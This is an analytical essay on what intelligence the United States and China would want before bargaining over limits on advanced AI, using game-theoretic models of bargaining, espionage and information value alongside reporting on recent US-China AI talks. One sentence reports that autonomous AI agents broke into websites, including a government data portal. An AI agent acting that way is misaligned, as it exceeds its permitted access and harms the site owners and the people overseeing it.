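# Intelligence gathering before negotiations on limits to AI

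## What would states need to know before bargaining over limits on AI?

Pre-negotiation intelligence is information that a state gathers, openly or secretly, before anyone proposes terms. If the United States and China were to bargain over limits on advanced AI, each would want to know how far the other's programme had come, what limits the other would accept, and how strong its own position was. Gathering this information costs money, and what a government learns may help the two sides reach a deal, shift the terms in its favour, or persuade it that continuing to race is better. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree to any limits.

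### The bargaining problem

Two parties have something to bargain over when both could gain from an agreement but disagree about its terms. A party's breakdown value is what it expects to get if the talks fail, and it will not sign a deal it values less than that. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to its breakdown value. If the range is empty, the parties will not agree on a treaty, however skilled their negotiators are.

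The standard model comes from the study of war. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) describes two countries disputing something divisible worth 1. A country that would win a war with probability p and suffer losses c from fighting expects p − c from war. Suppose the first country would win with probability 0.6 and each side would suffer losses of 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to the first country and 0.3 to the second, or 0.8 in total. Fighting therefore destroys 0.2, and both countries do better with any settlement that gives the first between 0.5 and 0.7.

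Fey and Ramsay write only about war, so applying their analysis to AI is an inference. A state's breakdown value would be what it expects from continuing to race, which is its chance of coming out ahead times the value of the lead, minus the expense and danger of racing. In the war model, fighting always destroys value, so both sides know that some settlement would be better for them than fighting. That assumption may not hold for AI. A state that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the race may value racing above anything its rival could offer, in which case no settlement would be acceptable to both sides.

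Talks can fail even where a range exists, because one party may have private information, which is knowledge relevant to the bargain that the other party lacks. Fey and Ramsay trace this explanation to several earlier writers, among them the political scientist James Fearon in 1995. Suppose the first country, whose breakdown value is still 0.5, makes a single offer, and the talks fail if the rival rejects it. The rival's cost of fighting is either 0.05 or 0.35, with equal odds, and only the rival knows which. The lowest offer it will accept is 0.35 if its cost is 0.05, and 0.05 if its cost is 0.35. An offer of 0.35 always succeeds and leaves the proposer 0.65. An offer of 0.05 succeeds half the time and gives the proposer 0.725 on average. The proposer therefore makes the lower offer, and half the time the talks fail even though there was a deal that both sides would have preferred to war.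 A rival with the lower cost cannot prevent this by announcing its cost, because a rival with the higher cost would announce the same thing.

A safe offer exists in that example, but ignorance about strength is worse because it can leave a country with no safe offer that it prefers to war. Suppose both countries know that war would do each of them 0.05 in damage, but only the rival knows whether its chance of winning is 0.8 or 0.2. The first country thinks the two are equally likely. A strong rival needs at least 0.75 to settle. A weak rival would settle for 0.15, but it will claim to be strong if that gets it better terms, so a settlement that never fails has to give either kind of rival 0.75. That would leave the first country with 0.25, which it refuses because it expects 0.45 from fighting. If war did 0.2 in damage to each side instead, the strong rival would need only 0.6, and the first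 country would accept the remaining 0.4 because it would expect only 0.3 from war.

Fey and Ramsay prove the general version without assuming who makes offers or in what order. They use the revelation principle, a theorem that any outcome of any bargaining procedure is also the outcome of a simpler one in which each side finds it best to report its information truthfully. So if none of these simpler procedures can guarantee peace, no procedure can. They find that some procedures always avoid war when the only uncertainty is about how much harm war would do to each side, but that every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war when the uncertainty is about strength and war would do little harm.

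For AI, the result suggests, again by inference, that ignorance about how capable a rival's programme is should obstruct agreement more than ignorance about how much the rival minds the costs of racing. It also suggests that the obstruction shrinks as both sides come to see an unrestrained race as more costly. A country that could tell the strong rival from the weak one in the example above could offer each a deal it would accept. The value of this knowledge to the country that obtains it (its private value) is distinct from its value to the two countries together (its joint value).

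### A threshold on training runs

Daley (2026) gives a concrete example of such an agreement in *Proving the Negative*. In it, the United States and China agree to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Neither may carry out a run above that threshold unless it has declared the run and monitors can follow it. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and asks for access when it finds a discrepancy.

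The agreement provides warning but sets no caps. Daley thinks warning appeals to both sides only if both expect development to continue, neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and each would lose more from being surprised than it would gain from concealment. If a large enough lead is decisive, the side in front has no reason to take part. Daley acknowledges that he assumes a bargaining range and does not establish one.

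The two sides' interests conflict over how high to set the threshold. A threshold just above the largest run the weaker side can manage would leave only the stronger side with anything to declare, while a low one would require both to open many more facilities, including some that do military work. A government that doesn't know where the two programmes stand cannot tell which of these effects its proposed number would have.

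### Four things to find out

A state may first try to learn its rival's capability, meaning how much compute the rival can assemble for one run and how much it gets out of that compute. Public statements are a poor guide. After the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. But Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks and was defending chip controls at the time. Even if he is right about the chips, Chinese organisations can rent computing power in data centres abroad, which is why Washington tightened the rules on remote access that same week.

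Willingness to accept limits is harder to observe, and asking about it openly is risky. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) concerns nuclear weapons, but its point applies more generally. A government that looks eager for an agreement invites the other side to demand concessions in return in some unrelated dispute, so each side has reason to understate its interest. Public statements give only hints. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report from December 2026, describes a Hong Kong forum where prominent Chinese experts rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow development. One of them, Gong Ke, nevertheless favoured safety standards and compulsory incident reports modelled on civil aviation's. That is some evidence that a duty to declare would meet less resistance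 in Beijing than a cap, though advisers at a conference do not commit their government.

A state may also need to gather intelligence about its own AI programme. Private companies build the leading American models, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither the American nor the Chinese government yet has institutions that combine the skill to evaluate models with authority over national security. Such a government may misjudge its own breakdown value as badly as its rival's. It may also struggle to explain incidents involving its own companies' systems. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who doubts that, after a similar incident between the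 two countries, either could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

States also need to know how dangerous the technology is and whether limits on it are feasible. Findings about the technology change both sides' breakdown values at once. Evidence that racing risks a catastrophe for everyone makes failure worse for both sides and widens the bargaining range, while evidence that the first state to reach some level of capability keeps its lead permanently may close it. Feasibility matters because compute is only a proxy for capability. Daley points out that better algorithms let a training run below the compute threshold produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch, and that a model can gain abilities from extra computation when it answers questions, with no new training run to declare.

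The questions below are inferences from Daley's case, sorted by what they concern.

| Subject | What Washington would want to know | What Beijing would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's capability | How large a run could China mount with domestic, imported and rented chips together? | How large are the runs that American laboratories plan, and how much of their lead comes from compute? |
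| The rival's willingness | Would Beijing admit monitors to sites that also do military work, and what would it ask for in return? | Would Washington ease chip controls as part of a deal, and would a later administration keep to it? |
| One's own programme | Which planned American runs cross the line, and what would monitors learn from them? | How badly do chip shortages hold Chinese laboratories back, and would declarations expose this? |
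| The technology | How long would a lead last, and how quickly will better algorithms make the threshold obsolete? | The same, and whether a developer can split a run across sites to stay below the line. |

### Intelligence before a deal, verification after it

Before a deal, a government uses intelligence to estimate quantities such as the size of a chip stock or the value that a rival puts on secrecy. These estimates help it decide what to propose and whether to propose anything. Verification, by contrast, uses agreed procedures to check that the parties keep to an agreement, for example by determining whether a particular run broke a rule. Before a deal, there is no rule to check against, and the other side has not consented to the collection and may be trying to mislead the government doing it.

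Negotiators can also use older information than monitors can. A six-month-old estimate of China's computing capacity can still help an American negotiator choose a threshold, but a monitor who discovers an undeclared training run six months late has probably failed, because by then the developer has trained the model and may have copied it.

Monitoring a deal and gathering intelligence before one require largely the same information, however. Daley lists what a monitor might ask for: chip inventories, how the chips are connected, how heavily the operator uses them, network traffic, and the training workload. An intelligence agency would want all of this before a deal. The overlap creates the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets a rival could exploit.

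### Where official talks stand

Fudan University dates official US-China contact on AI to the November 2023 summit in San Francisco, where the two presidents agreed to start government talks. The first round followed in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say that the Geneva meeting stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks. The first exchange took place that September during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid and constructive.

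The announcement came days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduces both governments' wording. The two texts agree on the substance, which is a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. The White House text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text schedules it in November.

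Neither text defined an incident. In October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the November dialogue might cover in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the two sides first had to settle what counts as a major risk, and then which incidents to report and how soon. Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

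Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department issued its new rules on remote access to chips. Trump said afterwards that both men favoured safeguards on at least a minimal basis. When asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in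 charge of military AI*.

The dialogue promised for November was a separate meeting. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. It is unclear whether it took place that day or what came of it. The two presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

All of this is far from an agreement on a compute threshold. Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". For now, the dialogue matters to bargaining mainly as a source of information. Two governments that compare testing methods and argue over the meaning of "incident" learn something about each other's competence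 and worries, even if they never discuss limits.

### Is there any deal to prepare for?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, claim that any agreement Beijing would sign would leave the United States below its breakdown value, or worse off than if talks failed. They put the chance that a treaty would limit frontier work in autocracies at essentially zero. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to the agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. China is behind in models and hardware, they say, so it gains from anything that slows the leader. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email. They recommend that Washington deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access without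 seeking its cooperation.

The argument about inspection is the weakest of these. It concerns how people use a model, whereas the threshold concerns how developers train one. Daley argues persuasively that a very large training run is a visible industrial event that needs chips, power and coordination. Dodge and Hochberg give little support for their argument about inspection, which appears in a section they say an AI model largely wrote. Their historical argument is stronger. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing, so better information would not have saved that treaty.

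Still, whether the bargaining range is empty is partly a question of fact, which is a reason to gather information. This is an inference from the bargaining model. Dodge and Hochberg's case depends on how far behind China is, how much it could hide, and how long Western control of key inputs will last, for which they cite estimates of five to ten years. If that control lasted only two years, the American breakdown value would be lower than they suppose and a deal they reject might be worth having, while fifteen years would strengthen their case for refusing. Their own policy needs much of the same intelligence, since denying China chips requires knowing where the chips go.

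The reply is weaker on the question of intentions. Dodge and Hochberg regard Beijing's intentions as already clear. A government that shared their certainty would refuse to negotiate whatever it learned about chips or training runs, so the intelligence would be worth gathering only to help it compete in the AI race.

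## When is intelligence about a rival worth its cost?

Before talks, a government has to weigh the cost of intelligence against its expected gain. That gain, the private value of the information, is the government's expected payoff with the information minus its expected payoff without it, both calculated before it knows what it will find. The joint value is the same difference in the summed payoffs of all the parties. A self-interested government will spend anything up to the private value. If the private value is higher than the joint value, the government may over-invest, spending more than would maximise the summed payoffs, and if it is lower, the government may under-invest.

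### One offer to a rival of unknown strength

An invented example shows how the two values can differ. Two states will share a gain of 1 if they agree on limits. One of them, the proposer, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other, the receiver. The proposer's breakdown value is 0.2. The receiver's is 0.2 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, and only the receiver knows which. A deal always gives the two states more in total, because without one they get a combined 0.4 if the receiver is weak and 0.8 if it is strong.

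In case A, the receiver is strong with probability 0.5. An offer of 0.6 always succeeds and leaves the proposer 0.4. An offer of 0.2 leaves the proposer 0.8 if the receiver is weak and its breakdown value of 0.2 if the receiver is strong and refuses, for an average of 0.5. The proposer therefore offers 0.2, and the talks fail half the time. If the proposer knew the receiver's strength, it would offer 0.2 to a weak receiver and 0.6 to a strong one, and earn 0.6 on average. The private value of this intelligence is therefore 0.1. The receiver gets the same payoff with or without the intelligence, 0.2 if weak and 0.6 if strong, so the joint value is also 0.1. All of it comes from deals that would otherwise have failed.

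In case B, only the odds change, and the receiver is strong with probability 0.8. The low offer would earn the proposer 0.32 on average, so the proposer offers 0.6 instead and earns 0.4, and the talks never fail. With intelligence, it can offer 0.2 whenever the receiver is weak, which raises its average payoff to 0.48. The extra 0.08 comes entirely out of the receiver's share, so the intelligence has no joint value, and the two states together lose whatever the proposer spends on it.

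Case C repeats case A, except that each failure also costs outsiders 0.3.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the receiver is strong | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of failure, without → with intelligence | 0.5 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.5 → 0 |
| Proposer's expected payoff | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 0.48 | 0.5 → 0.6 |
| Receiver's expected payoff | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.52 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| Outsiders' expected payoff | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | −0.15 → 0 |
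| Gain to everyone affected | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The proposer switches from the low offer to the high one when the chance of facing a strong receiver passes two-thirds. Intelligence is worth the most to the proposer at that point, about 0.13. That value goes from being entirely a joint gain just below two-thirds to including no joint gain just above it. The amount a government would pay for intelligence is therefore a poor guide to whether the two sides benefit.

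The value of intelligence about a rival depends on the offer a country would have made without it. If the example carries over to AI, intelligence on China's computing capacity helps both countries when Washington would otherwise have demanded terms that Beijing might refuse. If Washington would otherwise have made a cautious offer that Beijing was sure to accept, the intelligence only saves Washington some concessions.

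### Harm to people outside the talks

The outsiders in case C might be countries that have no advanced AI laboratories but would share the dangers of an unrestrained race. Intelligence prevents a failure half the time, which saves them 0.15 on average. The proposer gains 0.1, so the intelligence is worth 0.25 to the world. The proposer would turn down a study that cost 0.15, because it counts only its own gain, although the study would leave the world 0.1 better off. The same proposer had exactly the right incentive in case A, where only the two negotiating states counted.

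Outsiders do not always want talks to succeed, though. Two leading states could agree on limits that protect their lead and shut everyone else out. If each deal harmed outsiders by 0.3 and failure did them no harm, the intelligence in case A would be worth −0.05 to the world, because it would lead to more harmful deals. In case B, harm to outsiders does not change the intelligence's value, since the talks succeed with or without it.

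### Information that only moves wealth around

The reasoning behind case B comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), which describes an imaginary community of identical people who trade claims to corn. Each has 100 units now. Next year, either everyone will have 200 units, with probability 0.6, or everyone will have 80, with probability 0.4. Someone who secretly learns which it will be can sell the claims that will turn out worthless and buy more of those that will pay. This raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if he also speculates on the change in prices when the news comes out.

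If everyone learns the news at once, prices adjust, everyone still consumes the corn they started with, and expected utility stays at 9.54. The community should therefore pay nothing for the news, although any one member would pay a good deal to be the only one who had it.

Hirshleifer then added production. Each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 units next year, but has to choose in advance which of the two outcomes the investment will pay off in. Public information becomes useful, because everyone can invest for the outcome that will occur. Information that stays private is still useless to the community. Even the person who has it may keep investing for the outcome that won't occur, because he can sell the resulting claims at the old prices.

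This result applies only partly to negotiations. Hirshleifer assumed a market in which everyone knows what everyone else would accept and every worthwhile trade takes place. He set aside information about other people's offers, and allowed that it might benefit everyone by improving an imperfect process of exchange. A rival's breakdown value is this kind of information. His finding of zero social value therefore fits case B, where the deal goes through anyway, but gives no reason to expect waste in case A.

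He also thought that disagreement could make over-investment worse. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on his own horse would not pay for the race alone, but several owners who are each sure of winning would share the cost. Similarly, two governments that each believe their own laboratories are ahead might both pay for an expensive comparison of their models, even if the result would not change the limits they agreed on.

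*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) applies a similar distinction to buyers and sellers who can investigate an item before a sale. Some of what they learn is mere foreknowledge, but some can raise the item's value, for instance by revealing a better use for it. Shavell found that people have too much incentive to investigate if they can choose whether to disclose what they learn. In his model, requiring sellers to disclose is desirable, but buyers may need the right to keep quiet, because otherwise they will not look for useful information.

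In AI talks, evidence about which limits would reduce danger is probably the closest match to information that raises value, because both sides could use it to write a better agreement. Learning a month early that a rival is about to release a model is closer to foreknowledge. This comparison is an inference, because Shavell studied what people learn about the thing for sale, whereas a negotiator also wants to know what the other side would accept.

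### Better terms without any investigation

The ability to investigate can change a deal even if nobody uses it. In *Gathering Information before Signing a Contract*, Crémer and Khalil (1992) consider a buyer who offers a contract to a supplier when neither knows what production will cost. The supplier will find out for free after signing, but it can also pay to find out beforehand and refuse the contract if the cost is high. They assume that finding out early does not improve production, so the money is wasted. They show that the buyer's best contract never gives the supplier a reason to spend it.

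The proof is in the version of the article in Khalil (1991), *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*. Whenever a contract would lead the supplier to investigate its costs and refuse to sign if they were high, the buyer can add a clause that lets the supplier produce nothing for no payment. The supplier can then sign without investigating, use the clause if costs turn out to be high, and save the cost of the investigation. The buyer can reduce every payment by the amount saved.

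The buyer still pays for the supplier's ability to investigate. To keep the supplier from investigating, the buyer must limit what the supplier loses when costs are high. That loss, multiplied by the probability of high costs, cannot exceed the price of investigating. Suppose costs are high a quarter of the time. If the price of investigating rises by $1, the buyer can impose another $4 of loss on the supplier when costs are high. It can also pay $4 less when costs are low, because the supplier has less to gain by pretending that its costs are high. So while investigating is cheap, each $1 increase in its price transfers $4 from the supplier to the buyer.

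By inference, a state proposing limits on AI might include an exit clause so that the other side can sign without first spending a year finding out whether the limits are acceptable. In that case, a low intelligence budget would not show that information had no effect on the terms. Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Gathering Information Before Signing a Contract*, tested the theory in an experiment with 508 participants, some of whom could choose whether to gather information. They report that the theory was a useful guide to the relative size of offers and to decisions about gathering information, though participants in an experiment differ greatly from governments.

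Timing is a more serious problem for the comparison. Crémer and Khalil's supplier investigates after seeing the offer, but intelligence agencies start before a treaty is drafted. In *Strategic information gathering before a contract is offered* (Crémer, Khalil and Rochet, 1998), the party that will receive the offer can investigate before it is made. If the cost of investigating is moderate, that party investigates some of the time, so the wasteful spending that the contract in Crémer and Khalil's model prevented can occur.

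### When both sides spend

Two states that each spend to gain an advantage may end up with roughly the terms they would have had anyway. Glode, Green and Lowery (2012) model this for financial firms in *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race*. Expertise helps a firm in bargaining because it discourages the other side from exploiting it, but competitors invest too, and the advantage disappears. In an earlier version of the paper, traders face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose how much to invest before knowing whether they will make or receive an offer.

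The same thing can happen in case B. Suppose each state has an even chance of becoming the proposer and must decide beforehand whether to build an intelligence service for 0.03. The service will be worth 0.08 if the state proposes and nothing if it receives the proposal, so it is worth 0.04 on average. Each state therefore builds one, whatever the other does. On average, each gains 0.04 from its own service and loses 0.04 because of its rival's, so both are 0.03 worse off than if neither had built one.

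In case A, the same services would leave both states better off. Each would gain 0.05 on average from its own service and lose nothing from its rival's, for a net gain of 0.02 after costs. Spending by both sides cancels out when it only changes how they divide the gains, but not when it saves deals that would otherwise fail.

Expectations may also keep spending high. In *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, Pavan and Tirole (2023) study parties who secretly gather information before they design a contract, and find that they tend to gather as much as others expect them to. If this holds for governments, a state with a reputation for heavy spying may have more reason to spy heavily.

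### Spying on plans and spying on capabilities

A government might want to know how many advanced chips its rival has or what instructions the rival has given its negotiators. The difference matters because a rival that expects someone to read those instructions can choose them with that in mind.

Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, study games in which both players plan their moves in advance and one can buy imperfect information about the other's plan. In one of their examples, the chain-store game, a firm considers entering a market and the incumbent decides whether to fight or accommodate it. Fighting would hurt the incumbent once the rival had entered, so a threat to fight is normally not credible. But if the entrant can spy on the incumbent's plan, the incumbent has a reason to plan a fight, because the entrant may see the plan and stay out.

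The target can therefore benefit from spying. Solan and Yariv find that espionage occurs in this type of game if and only if the ordinary equilibrium payoff differs from the payoff when the target commits first and the spy responds. In an earlier version, Solan and Yariv (1998) found that when spying is cheap enough, some incumbents plan to fight and others to accommodate. If all incumbents had the same plan, entrants would have no reason to pay to see it.

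Suppose that in case A the proposer can read the receiver's binding instructions but cannot observe its strength. A weak receiver that expects this can order its delegation to refuse anything below 0.6. The proposer reads the order and offers 0.6, three times what the weak receiver would otherwise have got. A receiver of either kind could even demand almost 0.8, leaving the proposer with little more than 0.2, compared with the 0.5 it could have earned without spying.

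The receiver can do this only if its instructions really bind it, and governments can change their instructions at any time. A rival can't change its computing capacity nearly as quickly. This suggests that intelligence on capability is safer for a state to collect before AI talks, since a captured negotiating brief may contain demands that the rival wanted the other side to see.

### Imperfect signals, counter-offers and reactions

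The example so far assumes that intelligence is always right. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) drop this assumption in a model of a state that spies on a rival's effort to build a bomb. The state's intelligence about whether the rival's work has reached an advanced stage is correct with a fixed probability between one half and one, which both sides know.

The same kind of signal makes a large difference in case A. A report that is right no more than two-thirds of the time is worthless to the proposer, who makes the low offer regardless. At 80 per cent accuracy, the proposer follows the report and gains 0.04 instead of 0.1. The joint value falls less, to 0.08, because when the proposer mistakes a weak receiver for a strong one and offers it 0.6, the receiver gains what the proposer loses. The proposer therefore has too little incentive to buy intelligence, even though no outsiders are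 involved.

In case B, imperfect intelligence can do harm. With the same 80 per cent accuracy, the proposer gains 0.032 on average by making the low offer whenever it gets a report that the receiver is weak. But 16 per cent of the time the receiver is strong and refuses, and those talks would have succeeded without the intelligence. The two states together lose 0.032, before counting the cost of the intelligence.

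The single-offer assumption also matters, because it lets the proposer keep everything saved by avoiding a failure. Suppose instead that in case A a strong receiver can bargain for half of the 0.2 that a deal saves, and so gets 0.7. The proposer then earns 0.3, and its private value of information drops to 0.05, while the joint value stays at 0.1. If the proposer could make a second offer, it might also learn from a refusal without paying for intelligence. But a weak receiver would know this and might refuse the first offer in the hope of a better one.

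Finally, the receiver may change its behaviour when it knows or suspects that the proposer has investigated. *Information Gathering by a Principal* (Nosal, 2003) describes an entrepreneur who can test whether a new technology suits the workforce before investing in it and hiring a worker. If the worker knows that the entrepreneur has run the test, but not what it showed, she will accept only a contract that is good enough for her whatever the result. The entrepreneur then cannot offer a contract that spreads risk efficiently across the possible results, so he runs the test less often than would be socially best. If the worker cannot tell whether he has run it, he runs it more often on average, and may do so too often or too rarely.

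Nosal's entrepreneur learns about the quality of the project, not about what the worker would accept. The closest parallel in AI talks is a state that privately studies how well a proposed limit would work. Its rival may then treat the state's offer as a clue to what the study found.

Acting on intelligence can also reveal the spying. In the espionage model of Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a spy that acts boldly on what it has learned exposes itself, while holding back makes its target less suspicious and more likely to send truthful messages. Similarly, if a proposer suddenly made a very low offer to a weak rival, the rival might conclude that the proposer had been spying and conceal more, which would reduce the value of intelligence in later rounds of talks.

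## Can investing in information make agreement less likely?

In cases A and B the receiver knew its own strength from the start, so intelligence could only narrow an existing gap in knowledge. But a government may not know its own strength. If it investigates in secret, it creates private information, and talks that would have succeeded may fail.

### Learning one's own strength in secret

*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models this kind of investigation, which states carry out through secret exercises, weapons tests and proxy conflicts. Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. American administrations privately tried to gauge the political damage war would do them at home before fighting Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

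In the model, neither side initially knows how strong the receiver is, but the receiver can pay to find out. The proposer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether the receiver has investigated or what it found. If the receiver refuses, the two go to war. A strong receiver may be more likely to win, or it may suffer less from fighting. A parameter between 0 and 1, called interdependence, sets how much of the receiver's strength affects its chance of winning. At 1, anything that makes war better for the receiver makes it equally worse for the proposer. At 0, the receiver's strength changes only how much it suffers from fighting.

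Suppose the receiver's chance of winning averages 0.5, war costs each side 0.2 on average, and interdependence is 0.5. The receiver's strength is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range 0.4 wide. At the bottom of the range, the receiver wins with probability 0.4 and bears a cost of 0.3, so its breakdown value is 0.1. At the top, it wins with probability 0.6 and bears a cost of 0.1, so its breakdown value is 0.5. Its average breakdown value is 0.3.

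The proposer offers 0.3 if it is sure the receiver has not investigated. The receiver expects exactly that much from war, so it accepts, and the proposer keeps everything the two save by not fighting.

This offer also gives the receiver more reason to investigate than any other offer would. Half the time, the receiver would discover that war is worth more than 0.3 to it, by 0.1 on average, and would refuse. The other half of the time it would accept, as it would have without investigating. Investigating is therefore worth 0.05. If the receiver expected an offer of 0.4 instead, it would accept unless it learned that war was worth more than 0.4 to it. That happens a quarter of the time and gains it 0.05 on average, so investigating would be worth only 0.0125. Investigating would be worth the same if the receiver expected an offer of 0.2, which it would refuse unless it learned that war was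 worth less than 0.2 to it. Information is worth most to a receiver that is indifferent between accepting and refusing, and a proposer that wants the whole surplus makes an offer that leaves the receiver indifferent.

If the proposer is sure that the receiver has investigated, it offers more than 0.3, because an informed receiver would refuse 0.3 half the time. Adding 0.01 to the offer would win over another 2.5 per cent of possible receivers, and each war avoided would be worth 0.4 to the proposer, for a gain of 0.01. The proposer would also give the extra 0.01 to the half who would have accepted anyway, for a loss of 0.005. It therefore raises its offer until it reaches 0.433, which one receiver in six still refuses.

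### Why moderate costs are the most dangerous

When the receiver expects an offer of 0.433, investigating is worth only about 0.0056 to it. If investigating costs less than this, the receiver always investigates, and talks fail with probability 1/6. If it costs more than 0.05, the receiver never investigates, the proposer offers 0.3, and talks always succeed.

At costs between these two, neither outcome is stable. If the receiver never investigated, the proposer would offer 0.3 and the receiver would want to investigate. If the receiver always investigated, the proposer would offer 0.433 and investigating would no longer be worth the money. In equilibrium, the receiver investigates some of the time, and the proposer, not knowing whether it has, offers an amount between the two.

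The table applies Gibilisco and colleagues' formulas to this case. The receiver's payoff is what remains after it pays for any investigation.

| Cost of learning | Offer | Chance the receiver learns | Chance talks fail | Receiver's payoff | Proposer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.433 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.434 | 0.508 |
| 0.0125 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 0.517 |
| 0.03 | 0.345 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.345 | 0.534 |
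| Just under 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Over 0.05 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

As the cost of learning rises, the receiver learns less, which by itself would make failure less likely. But the receiver will accept a higher cost only if it expects a lower offer, closer to 0.3, and an informed receiver refuses such an offer more often. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that when uncertainty is low relative to the costs of war, the lower offers always affect the risk of failure more than the reduced learning does. The risk therefore climbs towards 1/3 as the cost of learning approaches 0.05, and then drops to zero.

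The proposer bears the loss. If learning is almost free, the receiver gets about 0.14 more than if it could not learn at all, and the proposer gets 0.19 less, so the information benefits the receiver but lowers their combined payoff. If learning costs just under 0.05, the receiver gets 0.3, the same as if it could not learn, and the proposer gets 0.15 less. In that case, the receiver would lose nothing by giving up the ability to investigate, if it could prove that it had done so.

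The order of events also matters. Gibilisco and colleagues point out that a proposer who moves first can sometimes prevent an investigation by making an offer good enough for the receiver to accept without one. Suppose learning costs 0.0125. An offer slightly above 0.4, made before the receiver can investigate, would always succeed and leave the proposer with almost 0.6 instead of 0.517. The proposer cannot get this result when the receiver decides whether to investigate before seeing the offer, because the proposer would cut its offer to 0.3 if it expected the receiver to stay ignorant. Gibilisco and colleagues think that a fluid crisis is more like their main model, but that a scheduled summit may be more like the version in which the offer comes first.

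### When learning saves a deal

With more uncertainty, or a less damaging war, learning can have the opposite effect. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by only 0.05, and the range of possible strengths is 0.8 wide. The receiver's breakdown value is then between 0.05 and 0.85, with an average of 0.45. The proposer would offer 0.45 to an uninformed receiver but only 0.25 to an informed one, because a slightly better offer would persuade few additional receivers to accept, and the proposer would gain little by avoiding war.

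An uninformed receiver always refuses 0.25, because it expects 0.45 from fighting. An informed receiver accepts 0.25 when it learns that it is weak, which happens a quarter of the time. So if the proposer offers 0.25, talks are more likely to succeed when the receiver has investigated.

If learning costs less than 0.025, the receiver always investigates, and talks fail 75 per cent of the time. Just above that cost, the receiver investigates only 73 per cent of the time, but the proposer still almost always offers 0.25. Receivers that have not investigated reject this offer, though they would have accepted 0.45, so the failure rate rises to 82 per cent. As the cost rises further, the proposer offers 0.45 more often, and the failure rate falls to 36 per cent as the cost approaches 0.1. Above 0.1, the receiver never investigates and talks always succeed.

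So moderate costs are again the most dangerous, although here the danger peaks at the lower end of the moderate range. Learning rescues some talks from a low offer, but the proposer makes that offer only because it thinks the receiver may have investigated. If learning were impossible, the proposer would not make the low offer.

The proposer offers more to an informed receiver than to an uninformed one when the width of the uncertainty is less than twice the combined cost of war, and offers less when it is greater.

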